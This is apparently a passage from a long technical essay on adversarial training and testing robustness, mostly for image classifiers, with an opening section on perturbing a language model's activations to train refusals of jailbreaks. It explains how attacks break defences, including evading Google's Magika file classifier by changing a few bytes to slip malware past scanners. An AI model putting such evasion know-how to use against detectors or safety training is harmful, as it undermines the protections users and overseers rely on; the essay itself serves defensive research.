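The training also includes a set of harmless requests with ordinary answers, which should limit the damage. If the perturbed activations for the request about the neighbour's house coincide with those for the request about one's own house, and the harmless set includes the second request, the two examples train the model towards opposite responses and the result will be a compromise. If the set doesn't include the second request, the model is trained only to refuse at those activations. The set therefore has to include the harmless requests closest to the harmful ones, which are also the hardest to think of.

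If the limit is too small, the labels are probably right, but the training doesn't cover jailbreaks that move the activations further. A partial check is to perturb the activations and have the model restate the request instead of responding to it. If it restated the question about the neighbour's house as one about its owner's lost keys, the limit would be too large for that example. The perturbation might also garble the restatement, so a garbled restatement would be less informative than a faithful one.

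## What retraining gains, what it costs, and whether it is a principled defence

Adversarial training works fairly well on the changes it covers. A network trained against changes of up to 8/255 per colour value resists new attacks of that size. It is much weaker against other kinds of change, even when the label copied from the original image is clearly still correct.

### Inside and outside the perturbation set

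*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) compares CIFAR-10 networks of the same design trained against different attacks. One attack changes each pixel by at most 8/255, the usual limit. Another limits the overall size of the change (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) to 1, which allows large changes to a few pixels. A third warps the image slightly, and the fourth alters its colours. The table gives the percentage of test images that each network classifies correctly, and the last column counts only images classified correctly under all four attacks.

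| Training | Clean | Per-pixel | Overall size | Warping | Recolouring | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Against per-pixel changes | 86.8 | 49.0 | 19.2 | 4.8 | 54.5 | 1.0 |
| Against changes of limited overall size | 85.0 | 39.5 | 47.8 | 7.8 | 53.5 | 4.0 |
| Against warping | 86.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 53.9 | 5.1 | 0.0 |
| Against the most damaging of the four | 84.0 | 25.7 | 30.5 | 40.0 | 63.8 | 21.4 |
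| With a learned perceptual distance | 71.6 | 28.7 | 33.3 | 64.5 | 67.5 | 27.8 |

Training against per-pixel changes also helped against recolouring, but hardly against warping. If an attacker could choose among the four attacks, this network would classify only 1% of images correctly. Training on all four raised that figure to 21.4% but roughly halved accuracy under the per-pixel attack. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) similarly reports that fine-tuning a robust CIFAR-10 network against natural-looking corruptions often lowered its resistance to changes of limited size.

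The perceptual distance gave the best protection overall but greatly reduced clean accuracy. However, *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) points out that the perceptual attack already contains a large part of the other attacks, so those attacks were not really unfamiliar. In the perceptual study, people also judged whether original and altered images looked the same, and their answers correlated closely with the learned distance (0.94). This is good evidence about which changes people notice, but nobody asked them whether the altered image still belonged to its original class.

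*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) tested networks on six attacks kept out of training, including simulated fog, simulated snow and changes to JPEG compression. It scores a network's accuracy under an attack as a percentage of the best accuracy achieved by adversarial training against that attack. On 100 classes from ImageNet, training against per-pixel changes within a radius of 8/255 raised the score for per-pixel attacks from 7.3 to 82.6, but the average for the six unfamiliar attacks only from 14.0 to 42.2. Increasing the radius to 32/255 raised the per-pixel score to 88.1 but lowered the unfamiliar average to 31.8, so a larger radius doesn't produce general robustness. Some of the strongest attacks may have produced images that confuse people too, but the scoring partly allows for this because it compares each network with the best one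 trained against the same attack.

*Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of robustness testing, reports a study in which Dai and colleagues tested 16 networks against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. When the attacker could pick the most damaging attack, the networks did worse than random guessing.

### Why clean accuracy falls

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) introduced the feature model described earlier. In that model, a small attack can reverse the thousands of weak features but not the one strong feature.

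Suppose the strong feature is right 95% of the time, and take 1,000 typical inputs. The strong feature points to the wrong class in 50 of them. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy makes at most 10 mistakes, so it must follow the weak features on at least 40 of those 50. An attacker now reverses the weak features everywhere. In the other 950 inputs, the strong and weak features now disagree, just as they did in the 50, and the classifier can't tell the two groups apart. It therefore follows the weak features on at least 80% of the 950, where doing so is now wrong. At most 190 of the 1,000 answers are right, which is 19%. In general, if the strong feature is right with probability p:

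accuracy under attack ≤ (p / (1 − p)) × clean error

More data would not help, since the bound applies even to a classifier that knows the exact distribution. Tsipras and colleagues also prove that ordinary training of a standard linear classifier on this task gives more than 99% accuracy on clean inputs and less than 1% under attack. Adversarial training gives an accuracy of p, here 95%, on both clean and attacked inputs.

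The proof depends on copying the original input's label to the perturbed input. Someone who calculated the most probable class would go by the weak features and give an attacked input the other label. If that person were the oracle, the most accurate classifier would make no exact-in-the-ball errors, and the trade-off would disappear. The trade-off is real only if people judge by the strong feature, as they may well do with photographs.

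Yang and colleagues replied that the trade-off is not inherent in real image data, because images of different classes lie much further apart than the usual attack radius. But data from the feature model would have such a gap too, so the gap cannot rule out this kind of trade-off. With 10,000 weak features and 50,000 inputs, even the closest pair from different classes would differ by about 4 in some feature, while the attack changes each feature by only 0.06.

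The effect on clean accuracy also depends on the amount of training data. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when examples were scarce, especially on MNIST, and reduced it when they used the full datasets. Accuracy and robustness can also conflict without any change in training method. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet networks and found that smaller changes to an image were enough to fool the more accurate ones.

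Papers on robust networks rarely report what the same network would score without adversarial training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) provides this baseline for 186 networks published up to 2024 and listed on RobustBench, a public leaderboard. In the table, accuracy under attack is measured with AutoAttack, and the last column gives the average loss of clean accuracy, in percentage points, compared with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design.

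| Dataset and limit | Networks | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value | 98 | 87.5 | 53.4 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, overall size 0.5 | 20 | 91.8 | 76.4 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per value | 38 | 66.6 | 32.1 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per value | 30 | 73.1 | 46.7 | 8.5 |

About half of these comparisons use a related design because no figure existed for the exact design. With exact matches only, the loss is 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 14.0 on CIFAR-100. For ImageNet, Bunzel took the ordinary networks' scores from the original training recipes. Later recipes score higher, so the true loss on ImageNet is probably larger. The most robust CIFAR-10 network reached 93.6% on clean images and 75.3% under attack. Both scores are much higher than the average robust network's, though the best ordinary network reaches 99.5%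 on clean images. We can't tell from these averages how much of the loss comes from wrong labels.

### More examples and more computing

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) prove that robustness can require far more training examples than ordinary accuracy does. Their main result is for two classes whose average inputs are opposite, with random noise around each average.

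Suppose each input has 10,000 numbers. For class A, each number averages either +1 or −1, in a pattern unknown to the learner, and class B has the opposite pattern. Each number also has noise with a standard deviation of 5. A learner with one class A example can use it as the weights of a linear classifier. For a new class A input, the score averages about 10,000 and typically varies by about 2,600, so it is almost never below zero and the classifier is almost always right.

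An attacker who changes every number by 0.5 can lower that total by about 20,000, which makes nearly every answer wrong. The attack works because the weights are too large. Their average size is about 4, while the true pattern has size 1, because most of each weight is noise from the single example. Averaging 100 examples cuts the noise to 0.5 and the average size of the weights to about 1. The attacker can then lower the total by only about 5,000, and the classifier still gives the right answer.

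In the general result, the number of examples needed for robustness grows roughly as ε² times the square root of the number of input values. Schmidt and colleagues prove a nearly matching lower limit for every learning method. In the example, a classifier based on the true pattern would stay correct under the same attack, so the original label is still right for the perturbed input, and the failure comes entirely from having too few examples.

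Whether robustness requires extra data depends on the kind of input. Schmidt and colleagues also study inputs whose values are all +1 or −1, much like the nearly black and white pixels of MNIST. Rounding each value before classifying the input removes small changes, so a single example is again enough. But rounding can also delete faint strokes that people would read as part of a different digit, as in the earlier example of the 1 and the 4.

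CIFAR-10 has no such shortcut. Schmidt and colleagues report a network that fitted its training images almost perfectly under attack but classified only 47% of attacked test images correctly. It reached about 87% on clean test images, so the overfitting mainly affected robustness. The usual remedy is more training images. According to *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026), leading methods now add synthetic images as well as the pseudo-labelled ones described earlier. The synthetic images come from diffusion models, which turn random noise into realistic pictures step by step.

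Adversarial training also needs more computation. A ten-step attack takes ten gradient calculations before the training step, so each update needs about eleven times as much computation as an ordinary one. Training with a single-step attack needs far less but, as Mądry and colleagues found, may give no protection against multi-step attacks.

*Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* (Ye, Wang and Bhandare, 2025) attacks only a quarter of the images in each batch, favouring those with a small margin between the score of the correct class and the highest score of any other class. On CIFAR-10, this gave 79.3% clean accuracy and 40.3% under a 40-step attack, compared with 78.7% and 38.0% when every image was attacked. Attacking a random quarter gave only 71.3% and 30.2%. Selecting by margin cut training time from 256 minutes to 199, a 22% reduction, although Ye and colleagues call it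 nearly twofold.

Images that are hard to classify may also be the easiest to turn into another class, so concentrating attacks on them could raise the share of copied labels that are wrong. Ye and colleagues, who chose such images, did not measure this.

### Magika

Magika is a neural network from Google that identifies a file's type from up to 1,536 of its bytes, taken from the beginning, middle and end. Gmail used it to help send attachments to the right malware scanner. An attacker who made Magika mistake a malicious PDF for another type of file could keep it away from the PDF scanner. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) found that changing 13 bytes could make Magika misidentify a file in 90% of cases without breaking the file.

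In file-type classification, it is unusually easy to justify giving a perturbed input the same label as the original. Many formats have comments or unused fields, and a PDF with a different comment is still a PDF. If an attack changes only such bytes, the original label stays correct, however a person or a network would classify the file.

Nasr and colleagues trained a private version of Magika on ordinary files and on files with up to 5, 10 or 15 changed bytes. They generated the changes by attacking the public version, which is simpler than standard adversarial training, where the attacks target the network being trained. Accuracy on ordinary files fell from 99% to 97% when they trained against up to 10 changed bytes, and to below 90% with 15. The private version resisted small changes, but attacks that changed more bytes than those used in training succeeded almost every time.

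If the training attacks changed only harmless bytes, wrong labels can't explain the lost accuracy. A more likely reason is that an attacker can write text typical of one format into the comments of another, so the network has to stop relying on clues that are useful in ordinary files. This would be the same trade-off as in the feature model.

Nasr and colleagues did not pursue adversarial training further, because even a small loss of accuracy would affect millions of users and an attacker could train similar networks and practise on those. Instead, they scrambled the input with a secret key, using one round of AES, a standard encryption method, on each block of 16 bytes. The network learns from scrambled files, so attackers without the key can only practise on networks with other keys. Even an attacker who trained 512 such networks had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. The scrambling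 takes less than a microsecond per file, and Google has deployed it in Gmail.

The key hides the network's weaknesses without removing them. An attacker who obtained the key and the network could still succeed, as could one who sent enough test files to the deployed system. Using more rounds of AES would hide more, but it makes the network much less accurate.

In security data, perturbed inputs can also be given their own label. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026) retrained classifiers that detect attacks on computer networks, putting perturbed attacks in a separate class, "adversarial". The average success rate of adversarial attacks fell from 0.56 to 0.25, though unevenly across attack types. The original classifiers had only two classes, so the extra class may account for part of the gain. The new label is correct whenever the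 attack program changed the input, but it teaches the classifier to recognise signs of known attacks, which a new attack may not leave.

### Whether the method only patches known attacks

Critics treat adversarial training as an add-on that repairs particular failures. Kang and colleagues object that existing defences assume the exact form of the attack is known in advance and use it in training, whereas real attackers change their methods. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) calls poor protection against unseen attacks the main drawback of adversarial training. Salvatore and colleagues think that even the most robust networks keep the defect that makes them vulnerable. They also point out that measured robust accuracy is only an upper limit, because a stronger attack could lower it.

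Tsipras and colleagues describe adversarial training as robust optimisation, an established approach that chooses the option with the best worst case. On this view, the perturbation set and the labels define the problem, and the attack is only a way to compute the maximum in Mądry and colleagues' formula. If the attack found the true worst point and training found the best parameters, the solution would be exact for that set and those labels.

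Adversarial training does more than patch the attacks it generates, as its defenders argue. The network trained against per-pixel changes kept 49.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, which includes an attack that uses no gradients. Adversarial training also does not always leave the cause of the vulnerability in place. In the feature model, it stops the classifier from using the weak features that make it vulnerable.

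But even an exact solution can fail if the set of allowed changes is poorly chosen. If the set leaves out warping, the model can still fail on warped images, and if it includes changes that turn a horse into a dog, the model is still trained to label the result "horse". No one has been able to write down the full set of changes that people ignore. The method is principled, but its user must still choose the set and the labels, which is the hardest part of the problem.

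### What certified training adds

Certified training computes a provable upper bound on the loss over the whole perturbation set, rather than searching the set for a point with high loss, and then adjusts the network to lower that bound. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) treats this as separate from adversarial training and says that the best way to defend a network remains an open question.

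A simple way to get such a number is to follow the range of possible values through the network. Suppose an input value x can lie anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, and two units both output x. The score is the first unit minus the second plus 0.05, and a positive score means the right class. The score is always 0.05, so the network is always right. But a program that tracks each unit's range separately calculates that the score could be anywhere from −0.15 to 0.25, so it can't certify the answer even though no attack could change it.

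Errors of this kind grow as the ranges pass through more layers. Training can reduce them, but it then favours networks that are easy to analyse but possibly less accurate. Another method, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of the input and returns the network's most common answer. Its guarantee usually covers changes up to a certain overall size, and it holds with high probability because it relies on a sample of noisy copies. Programs that check proofs can also be wrong. Talluri reports that He and colleagues found bugs in three established ones.

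The usual certificate proves that the network's answer matches the original label throughout the perturbation set. This rules out constant-in-the-ball errors, but it still relies on the original label being correct everywhere in the set. If a perturbation in the set changes the true class, the certificate proves that the network gets that input wrong, as happened with the certified MNIST model.

### The dimension study

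Salvatore and colleagues offer a geometric explanation for adversarial examples in their preprint of March 2026. They consider all the inputs that a network classifies as, say, "cat" with a probability above 90%. They argue that if these inputs spread in nearly every possible direction, any other image will be close to some of them, and a small change will be enough to make the network classify it as "cat" too.

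To draw samples from this region, they start from an image of random noise and adjust it with the gradient until the network is more than 90% confident. They then measure the dimension of the samples, mainly with the participation ratio:

dimension = (sum of the variances)² / (sum of the squared variances)

The variances are measured along the main directions in which the samples differ. If the samples vary equally in three directions, the ratio is 3. If the variances are 9, 0.5 and 0.5, the ratio is 10² / 81.5, or about 1.2, because nearly all the variation is in one direction.

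For a standard CIFAR-10 network with no robust accuracy, the ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. For real photographs of one class it was about 10, and a second method based on distances between neighbouring samples gave about 20. Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had lower dimensions, but even the most robust had a ratio of about 250. Most samples still looked like noise to people. The few that looked like a horse, a dog or a deer came from the robust networks' lowest-dimensional classes.

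The correlation is clear, but part of it may come from how the samples were drawn. If a network is so fragile that a tiny change to almost any noise image makes it classify the image as a cat with high confidence, the samples are nearly the same as the noise they started from. Random noise varies equally in all 3,072 directions, so the measured dimension will be close to 3,072. With a robust network, the search has to move further from the noise, often towards patterns that many samples share, and the measured dimension falls. Fragility could therefore cause the high measured dimension rather than result from it.

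The confidence threshold could also contribute. Robust networks are typically only 60% to 70% confident when they classify a test image correctly, so the inputs they classify with over 90% confidence are unusually clear examples. Ordinary networks are often over 95% confident, so inputs that pass the 90% threshold are not unusually clear for them. Robust networks also mostly come from adversarial training, which could lower the dimension and raise robustness through separate mechanisms.

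Salvatore and colleagues also repeated the search from real images. The distances to the "truck" region closely followed those from noise, so the distance results do not depend on starting from noise. They also calculated that, in a simplified model, the squared distance from a random point to the region falls from about 500 to about 50 as the region's dimension rises. But changing every colour value by 8/255 gives a squared distance of only about 3, so high dimension alone would not put the region within an attacker's reach in that model.

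A direct test would be to lower the dimension without training on attacks and see whether robustness improves. None of the 18 networks was trained specifically to lower it. If robustness did improve, that would strongly support the theory and might provide a new defence. If dimension is the cause, the drop in dimension from about 3,060 to 250 suggests that adversarial training does address it.

The study also exposes a gap in the labels. A CIFAR-10 network has to assign every input to one of ten classes, and adversarial training provides labels only for points close to photographs. The training data contains no noise labelled "none of these", so it is unsurprising that the network can label noise confidently.

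### Defences that do not train on attacks

Diffusion purification leaves the classifier as it is and cleans its input. It adds enough random noise to drown out an attacker's changes, uses a diffusion model to remove the noise, and classifies the result. Since nobody has to choose an attack for training, the method might protect against unfamiliar ones. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* reports much better results than adversarial training on attacks left out of that training. *Threat Model-Agnostic Adversarial Defense using Diffusion Models* (2022) reports the best average accuracy across four combinations of distance and radius, although adversarially trained networks did very well on the combination they were trained for.

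Those results have not held up well. Talluri reports that Kassis and colleagues (2025) broke purification defences by computing the gradient through the diffusion steps correctly and testing enough random draws. The defence still failed when it took a majority vote over several cleaned copies, and another group independently confirmed the finding. The earlier tests had apparently used attacks that were too weak.

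Purification doesn't avoid the labelling problem either. The added noise removes fine detail, and the diffusion model replaces it with plausible detail. If an attack has made a frog look half like a deer, the cleaned picture may show a clear frog or a clear deer, and someone still has to decide which label is right.

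## Checking whether the retrained model is robust

Weak tests have made many defences look better than they were. A developer who has retrained a model should therefore check it in several ways:

1. State the perturbation set, including the distance and the radius.
2. Run strong attacks of several kinds on test images.
3. Adapt the attacks to the defence.
4. Look for signs that the defence only hides the gradients that attacks rely on.
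5. Have people label a sample of the attacked images.

A robustness score applies only to the set of perturbations being tested, so the evaluation starts by defining that set. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) explain in *RobustBench* that computing robust accuracy exactly is generally infeasible, even when perturbations are limited to a fixed radius. Researchers instead attack each test image and count the images on which every attack fails. A stronger attack might succeed on some of those images, so the result is an upper bound on robust accuracy.

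Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy only if the original labels still apply. If an attack changes an image's true class and the model names the new class, the score counts that correct answer as an error. Croce and colleagues rely on standard perturbation radii that researchers chose so that the true label should stay the same.

### What AutoAttack does

Projected gradient descent (PGD) can fail to find adversarial examples even when a model isn't robust. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attribute these failures to its fixed step size and its use of cross-entropy loss. Their version, Auto-PGD, starts with steps of twice the perturbation radius and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or the best loss has stopped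 improving, it halves the step size and restarts from the best point so far. With cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD did better than the best of six ordinary PGD versions on 32 of 43 models.

Cross-entropy causes trouble when a model is extremely confident. Suppose a model gives three classes scores of 5, 3 and 1, and the first class is correct. The model's probability for that class is 0.87. Multiplying every score by 100 leaves all the model's answers the same, but the probability is now so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1. The gradient becomes zero, and the attack has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein therefore add a second loss:

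loss = −(score of the labelled class − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

The scores 5, 3 and 1 give a loss of −(5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = −0.5, and the scores 500, 300 and 100 give the same loss. The loss is above zero only when the model's answer differs from the label.

AutoAttack combines four attacks:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy.
- Auto-PGD with a version of the second loss, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn.
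- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that fools the model.
- Square Attack, which tries random changes and uses only the model's outputs, with up to 5,000 queries per image.

Each attack runs only on the images that the model still classifies correctly after the earlier ones, so an image counts towards the model's robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail. Croce and Hein tested more than 50 models from 35 papers. AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original paper reported for all but two models, and the difference was more than ten percentage points for 13 of them. They propose AutoAttack as a "minimal test" for new defences, and a particular defence may still be vulnerable to stronger attacks.

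### Defences that hide their gradients

A defence can stop gradient attacks without correcting the model's mistakes. Suppose a program rounds every brightness value to the nearest multiple of 10 before classifying an image. A tiny change to one value usually has no effect after rounding, so the gradient is zero. But a change of 8 moves most values to a different multiple, so the model may still be easy to fool.

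*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one machine learning conference and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The paper's attacks defeated six of these completely and the seventh partly. The other two defences were both forms of adversarial training.

To attack the rounding defence, they would run the model normally but compute the gradient as if rounding returned its input unchanged. If a defence makes random changes to its input, they average the gradient over many random draws. They also list five signs that a defence is hiding its gradients:

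- A single-step attack works better than a multi-step one.
- An attack that sees only the model's outputs works better than one that uses gradients.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images. (It could replace the whole picture, so it should always succeed.)
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- A larger radius does not make attacks more successful.

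Any of these signs is a reason to distrust a robustness score, but their absence does not prove that the score is right. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn that researchers have begun to treat the list as a conclusive test, although it does not cover every case. They are mainly concerned with defences that add random noise inside the network.

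A more recent defence shows how much an adapted attack can matter. Fort and Lakshminarayanan's "Ensemble everything everywhere" gives a network several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions and combines predictions from several of its layers. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) plotted the loss around an image and found a surface full of spikes, on which gradient descent gets stuck. They also tested the original attack on a network modified so that every input had an adversarial example nearby. The attack should have found one every time, but it did so in only 60% of the tests.

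They then built a stronger attack in stages. The table gives the defence's accuracy on 100 CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 8/255.

| Attack | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 |
| Projected gradient descent with 500 steps | 54.0 |
| The same, made against a copy that simply averages the layers' predictions | 32.6 |
| The same, with gradients averaged over random draws | 27.5 |
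| The same, with more steps, more draws and a different loss | 11.3 |

The defence had looked convincing partly because attacks on it with no limit on perturbation size produced recognisable pictures. An attack aimed at "cat" produced something like a cat, as attacks on robust networks often do. Zhang and colleagues show that a network can yield such pictures and still be easy to fool.

Attacks can contain errors as well. In an earlier version of the study, the attack ran in stages, and each stage measured the allowed change from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image. The total change could therefore reach ten times the limit, and changes over the limit make a model look weaker than it is. Fort, one of the defence's developers, found the mistake. Zhang and colleagues now save the attacked images and check them with a separate program, which is a sensible precaution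 for any evaluation.

### The RobustBench leaderboard

RobustBench lists robust models and their scores under AutoAttack, along with any lower score from another attack. Croce and colleagues exclude from the list models with zero gradients, models whose answers are random, and models that run an optimisation routine on each input. These features often make standard attacks fail without adding much robustness.

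The leaderboard also flags a score as possibly unreliable if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the gradient attacks have finished. Croce and colleagues added this warning because of one defence whose developers had reported 52.4% robust accuracy. AutoAttack reduced it to 18.5%, and repeating Square Attack from 30 starting points reduced it to 7.4%. Scores for adversarial training have fallen much less. The CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues scored 45.8% in their own 20-step test and 44.0% on RobustBench.

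Bartoldson and colleagues' 2024 model led the RobustBench rankings for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in April 2026. It correctly classifies 93.68% of clean images and 73.71% of attacked ones. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, from June 2026, still ranks it first.

A modified version of the same model has a higher AutoAttack score but ranks second. *MeanSparse* (2024) adds a step that suppresses small variations in the network's internal values. The modified model scored 78.21% under a 50-step gradient attack and 75.28% under AutoAttack (the figure in Bunzel's comparison). An attack that replaces the added step when computing the gradient lowered the score to 73.10%. All three figures are upper bounds on the same model's robustness, so the lowest is the most informative.

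Bunzel's list, published in July 2026, contains no CIFAR-10 model from after 2024. Progress may have slowed, or the list may be missing better models because the leaderboard only includes models that researchers submit and that meet its rules.

### How far larger models and more data could go

Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of different sizes to see whether scale alone could solve the problem. In more than 230 training runs, they varied the number of parameters from 6 million to 316 million and the number of synthetic training images from 5 million to 100 million, with a few larger runs. They also varied the quality of the synthetic images, which they measured by FID, a score that falls as the images become more like real ones. For a perfect FID of 0, their scaling law is:

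loss = 6.69 / N^0.24 + 9.89 / D^0.23 + 0.48

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The loss combines performance on clean and attacked test images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but the 0.48 term stays the same.

A straight line fitted to the trained networks converts this loss to accuracy under a 40-step attack:

accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss

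A loss of 0.48 corresponds to a robust accuracy of 89.8%, matching the predicted plateau near 90%. Poorer images lower the plateau. At an FID of 1.65, the best image quality Bartoldson and colleagues had, the remaining loss is 0.56 and the plateau is about 84%. Their best model used roughly 366 million parameters and 500 million images of that quality, for which the formulas predict about 74%. It scored 73.71% under AutoAttack, which usually gives about one percentage point less than the 40-step attack.

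Getting closer to the plateau takes far more computing. Halving the first two terms takes about 370 times as much, even if the network and the dataset grow in the most efficient proportion. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take roughly 10^30 operations, even with unlimited CIFAR-10 images. That is some 700 million times the computing used for their best model, and would take 25,000 high-end chips about 3,000 years.

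The estimate is very uncertain because the curve is almost flat there. With the published values, the formulas give about 89% at 10^30 operations and never quite reach the estimated human performance of 90.46%. Another version of the law has a remaining loss of 0.52, which the same conversion turns into a plateau of 87%. The conversion relies on networks whose losses were probably about 0.7 or more, so it is untested near 0.48. The law also covers only one family of networks and one training method, and a better method could have a different plateau.

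### What people saw in the images that fooled the model

Wrong labels could explain some of the remaining loss, so Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 images out of 10,000 that their best model got wrong under AutoAttack. Three members of the team labelled all of these attacked images, choosing one of the ten classes and marking their confidence as low or high, then did the same for the original images. GPT-4, a language model that can also read images, labelled the attacked images as a fourth rater.

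The researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were invalid.

| Result under AutoAttack | Images | Percentage of the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 7,371 | 73.71 |
| Wrong on a valid image | 1,902 | 19.02 |
| Wrong on an invalid image | 727 | 7.27 |

Without the invalid images, the model gets 7,371 of 9,273 right, which raises its score to 79.49%. Of the original 26.29 percentage points of error, 7.27 (28%) come from invalid images and 19.02 (72%) come from images that still show their original class. Bad labels therefore account for a substantial part of the error, but most of it would remain without them.

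Some of that remaining error was present before the attack. The model's clean accuracy was 93.68%, so it misclassified 632 unperturbed images. Even if all 632 were among the valid images, the model classified at least 1,270 other valid images correctly before the attack and wrongly afterwards. The attack therefore caused at least 12.7 points of error on images whose copied labels are correct.

In about 284 of the invalid images (39%), most of the people made the same wrong choice as the model, so the attack seems to have produced a picture of another class. The other 443 or so showed nothing clear, so relabelling them with a single class could not have fixed them, though a soft label might have described them.

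### How much weight the human study can bear

The human score of 90.46% rests partly on an assumption. On average, the three people got 1,675 of the 2,629 attacked images right, or about 64%. Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would get all of the other 7,371 right, which makes 9,046 out of 10,000. They point out that this is not what people would score if someone attacked them directly, because AutoAttack generated these images to fool the network.

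They regard the match between the human score and the predicted plateau as support for both. The match is suggestive, but the human score depends on which network the attack targeted, and the plateau depends on the form of the law. The count of invalid images also gives a different limit, since a model that got every valid image right and every invalid one wrong would score 92.73%.

Three raters from one research team are too few to settle how many images are invalid. The rule also tends to count doubtful images as valid. If an image looks equally like a horse and a dog, and the three raters and GPT-4 each pick one at random, at least two of the four will choose the original label 69% of the time. Adding GPT-4 can only increase the number of images counted as valid, because its wrong answers do not count against an image.

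However, the attack may not have caused all 727 failures. The people were about 25% less accurate on the attacked images than on the originals, so they must have mislabelled more than a tenth of the originals. Some CIFAR-10 images are hard to recognise even without perturbation.

Nobody labelled the 7,371 attacked images that the benchmark counted as correct. The benchmark accepts the original label even if the attack changed an image's class, so any excessive invariance on these images would go undetected, as it did in the certified MNIST model. If 2% of them had changed class, the model would have 147 more errors.

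Dropping an invalid image also removes a test that the model might have failed. AutoAttack may have made a horse unrecognisable even though a smaller change would have fooled the model and left the horse clear. If such a change exists for every invalid image, the model's robust accuracy is still 73.71%. If none exists, the model withstands every valid change to those 727 images, and its score should rise to 80.98%. To find out, a tester could reduce each perturbation step by step until people recognise the original class again, then check whether the model is still wrong.

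Bartoldson and colleagues recommend new attacks that produce only valid images. Their benchmark without the 727 images is a temporary substitute, but it doesn't compare models fairly because they removed only images that their own model had misclassified. Attacks on another model would make different images invalid, so each model needs its own labels. They have put some of their images in a public quiz so that people outside the team can add to the estimate.

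### Labelling a sample of attacked images

A developer can avoid several of these problems by planning the labelling before the attack:

1. Save every attacked image and check with a separate program that it lies within the perturbation set.
2. Draw random samples both from the images that fooled the model and from those that did not.
3. Ask people outside the team to label them without seeing the original label or the model's answer. Let them answer "unclear" as well as choosing a class.
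4. Have different people label the originals, to find images that were unclear before the attack.
5. Decide in advance how much agreement makes an image valid.
6. Report the usual score, the score on valid images and the score against people's labels, with the size of each sample.

The samples can be small. If about 28% of the errors are on invalid images, labelling 860 errors is enough to estimate that share to within three percentage points, with 95% confidence. If people label 500 of the images that the model got right and find none invalid, then probably fewer than 0.6% of all the images it got right are invalid. With five people per image and three seconds per judgement, labelling these 1,360 images and their originals would take about 11 hours of work and cost $170 at $15 an hour.

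Scoring the model against people's labels can miss some failures. A model that answers "dog" when an attack has turned a horse into a dog should get credit for that image, but it may still fail at another point in the perturbation set. The attack would not have found that failure, because it stopped once the model's answer differed from "horse". A fuller test would continue from there and search for a change that makes the model disagree with people, which means asking them for new labels during the search.
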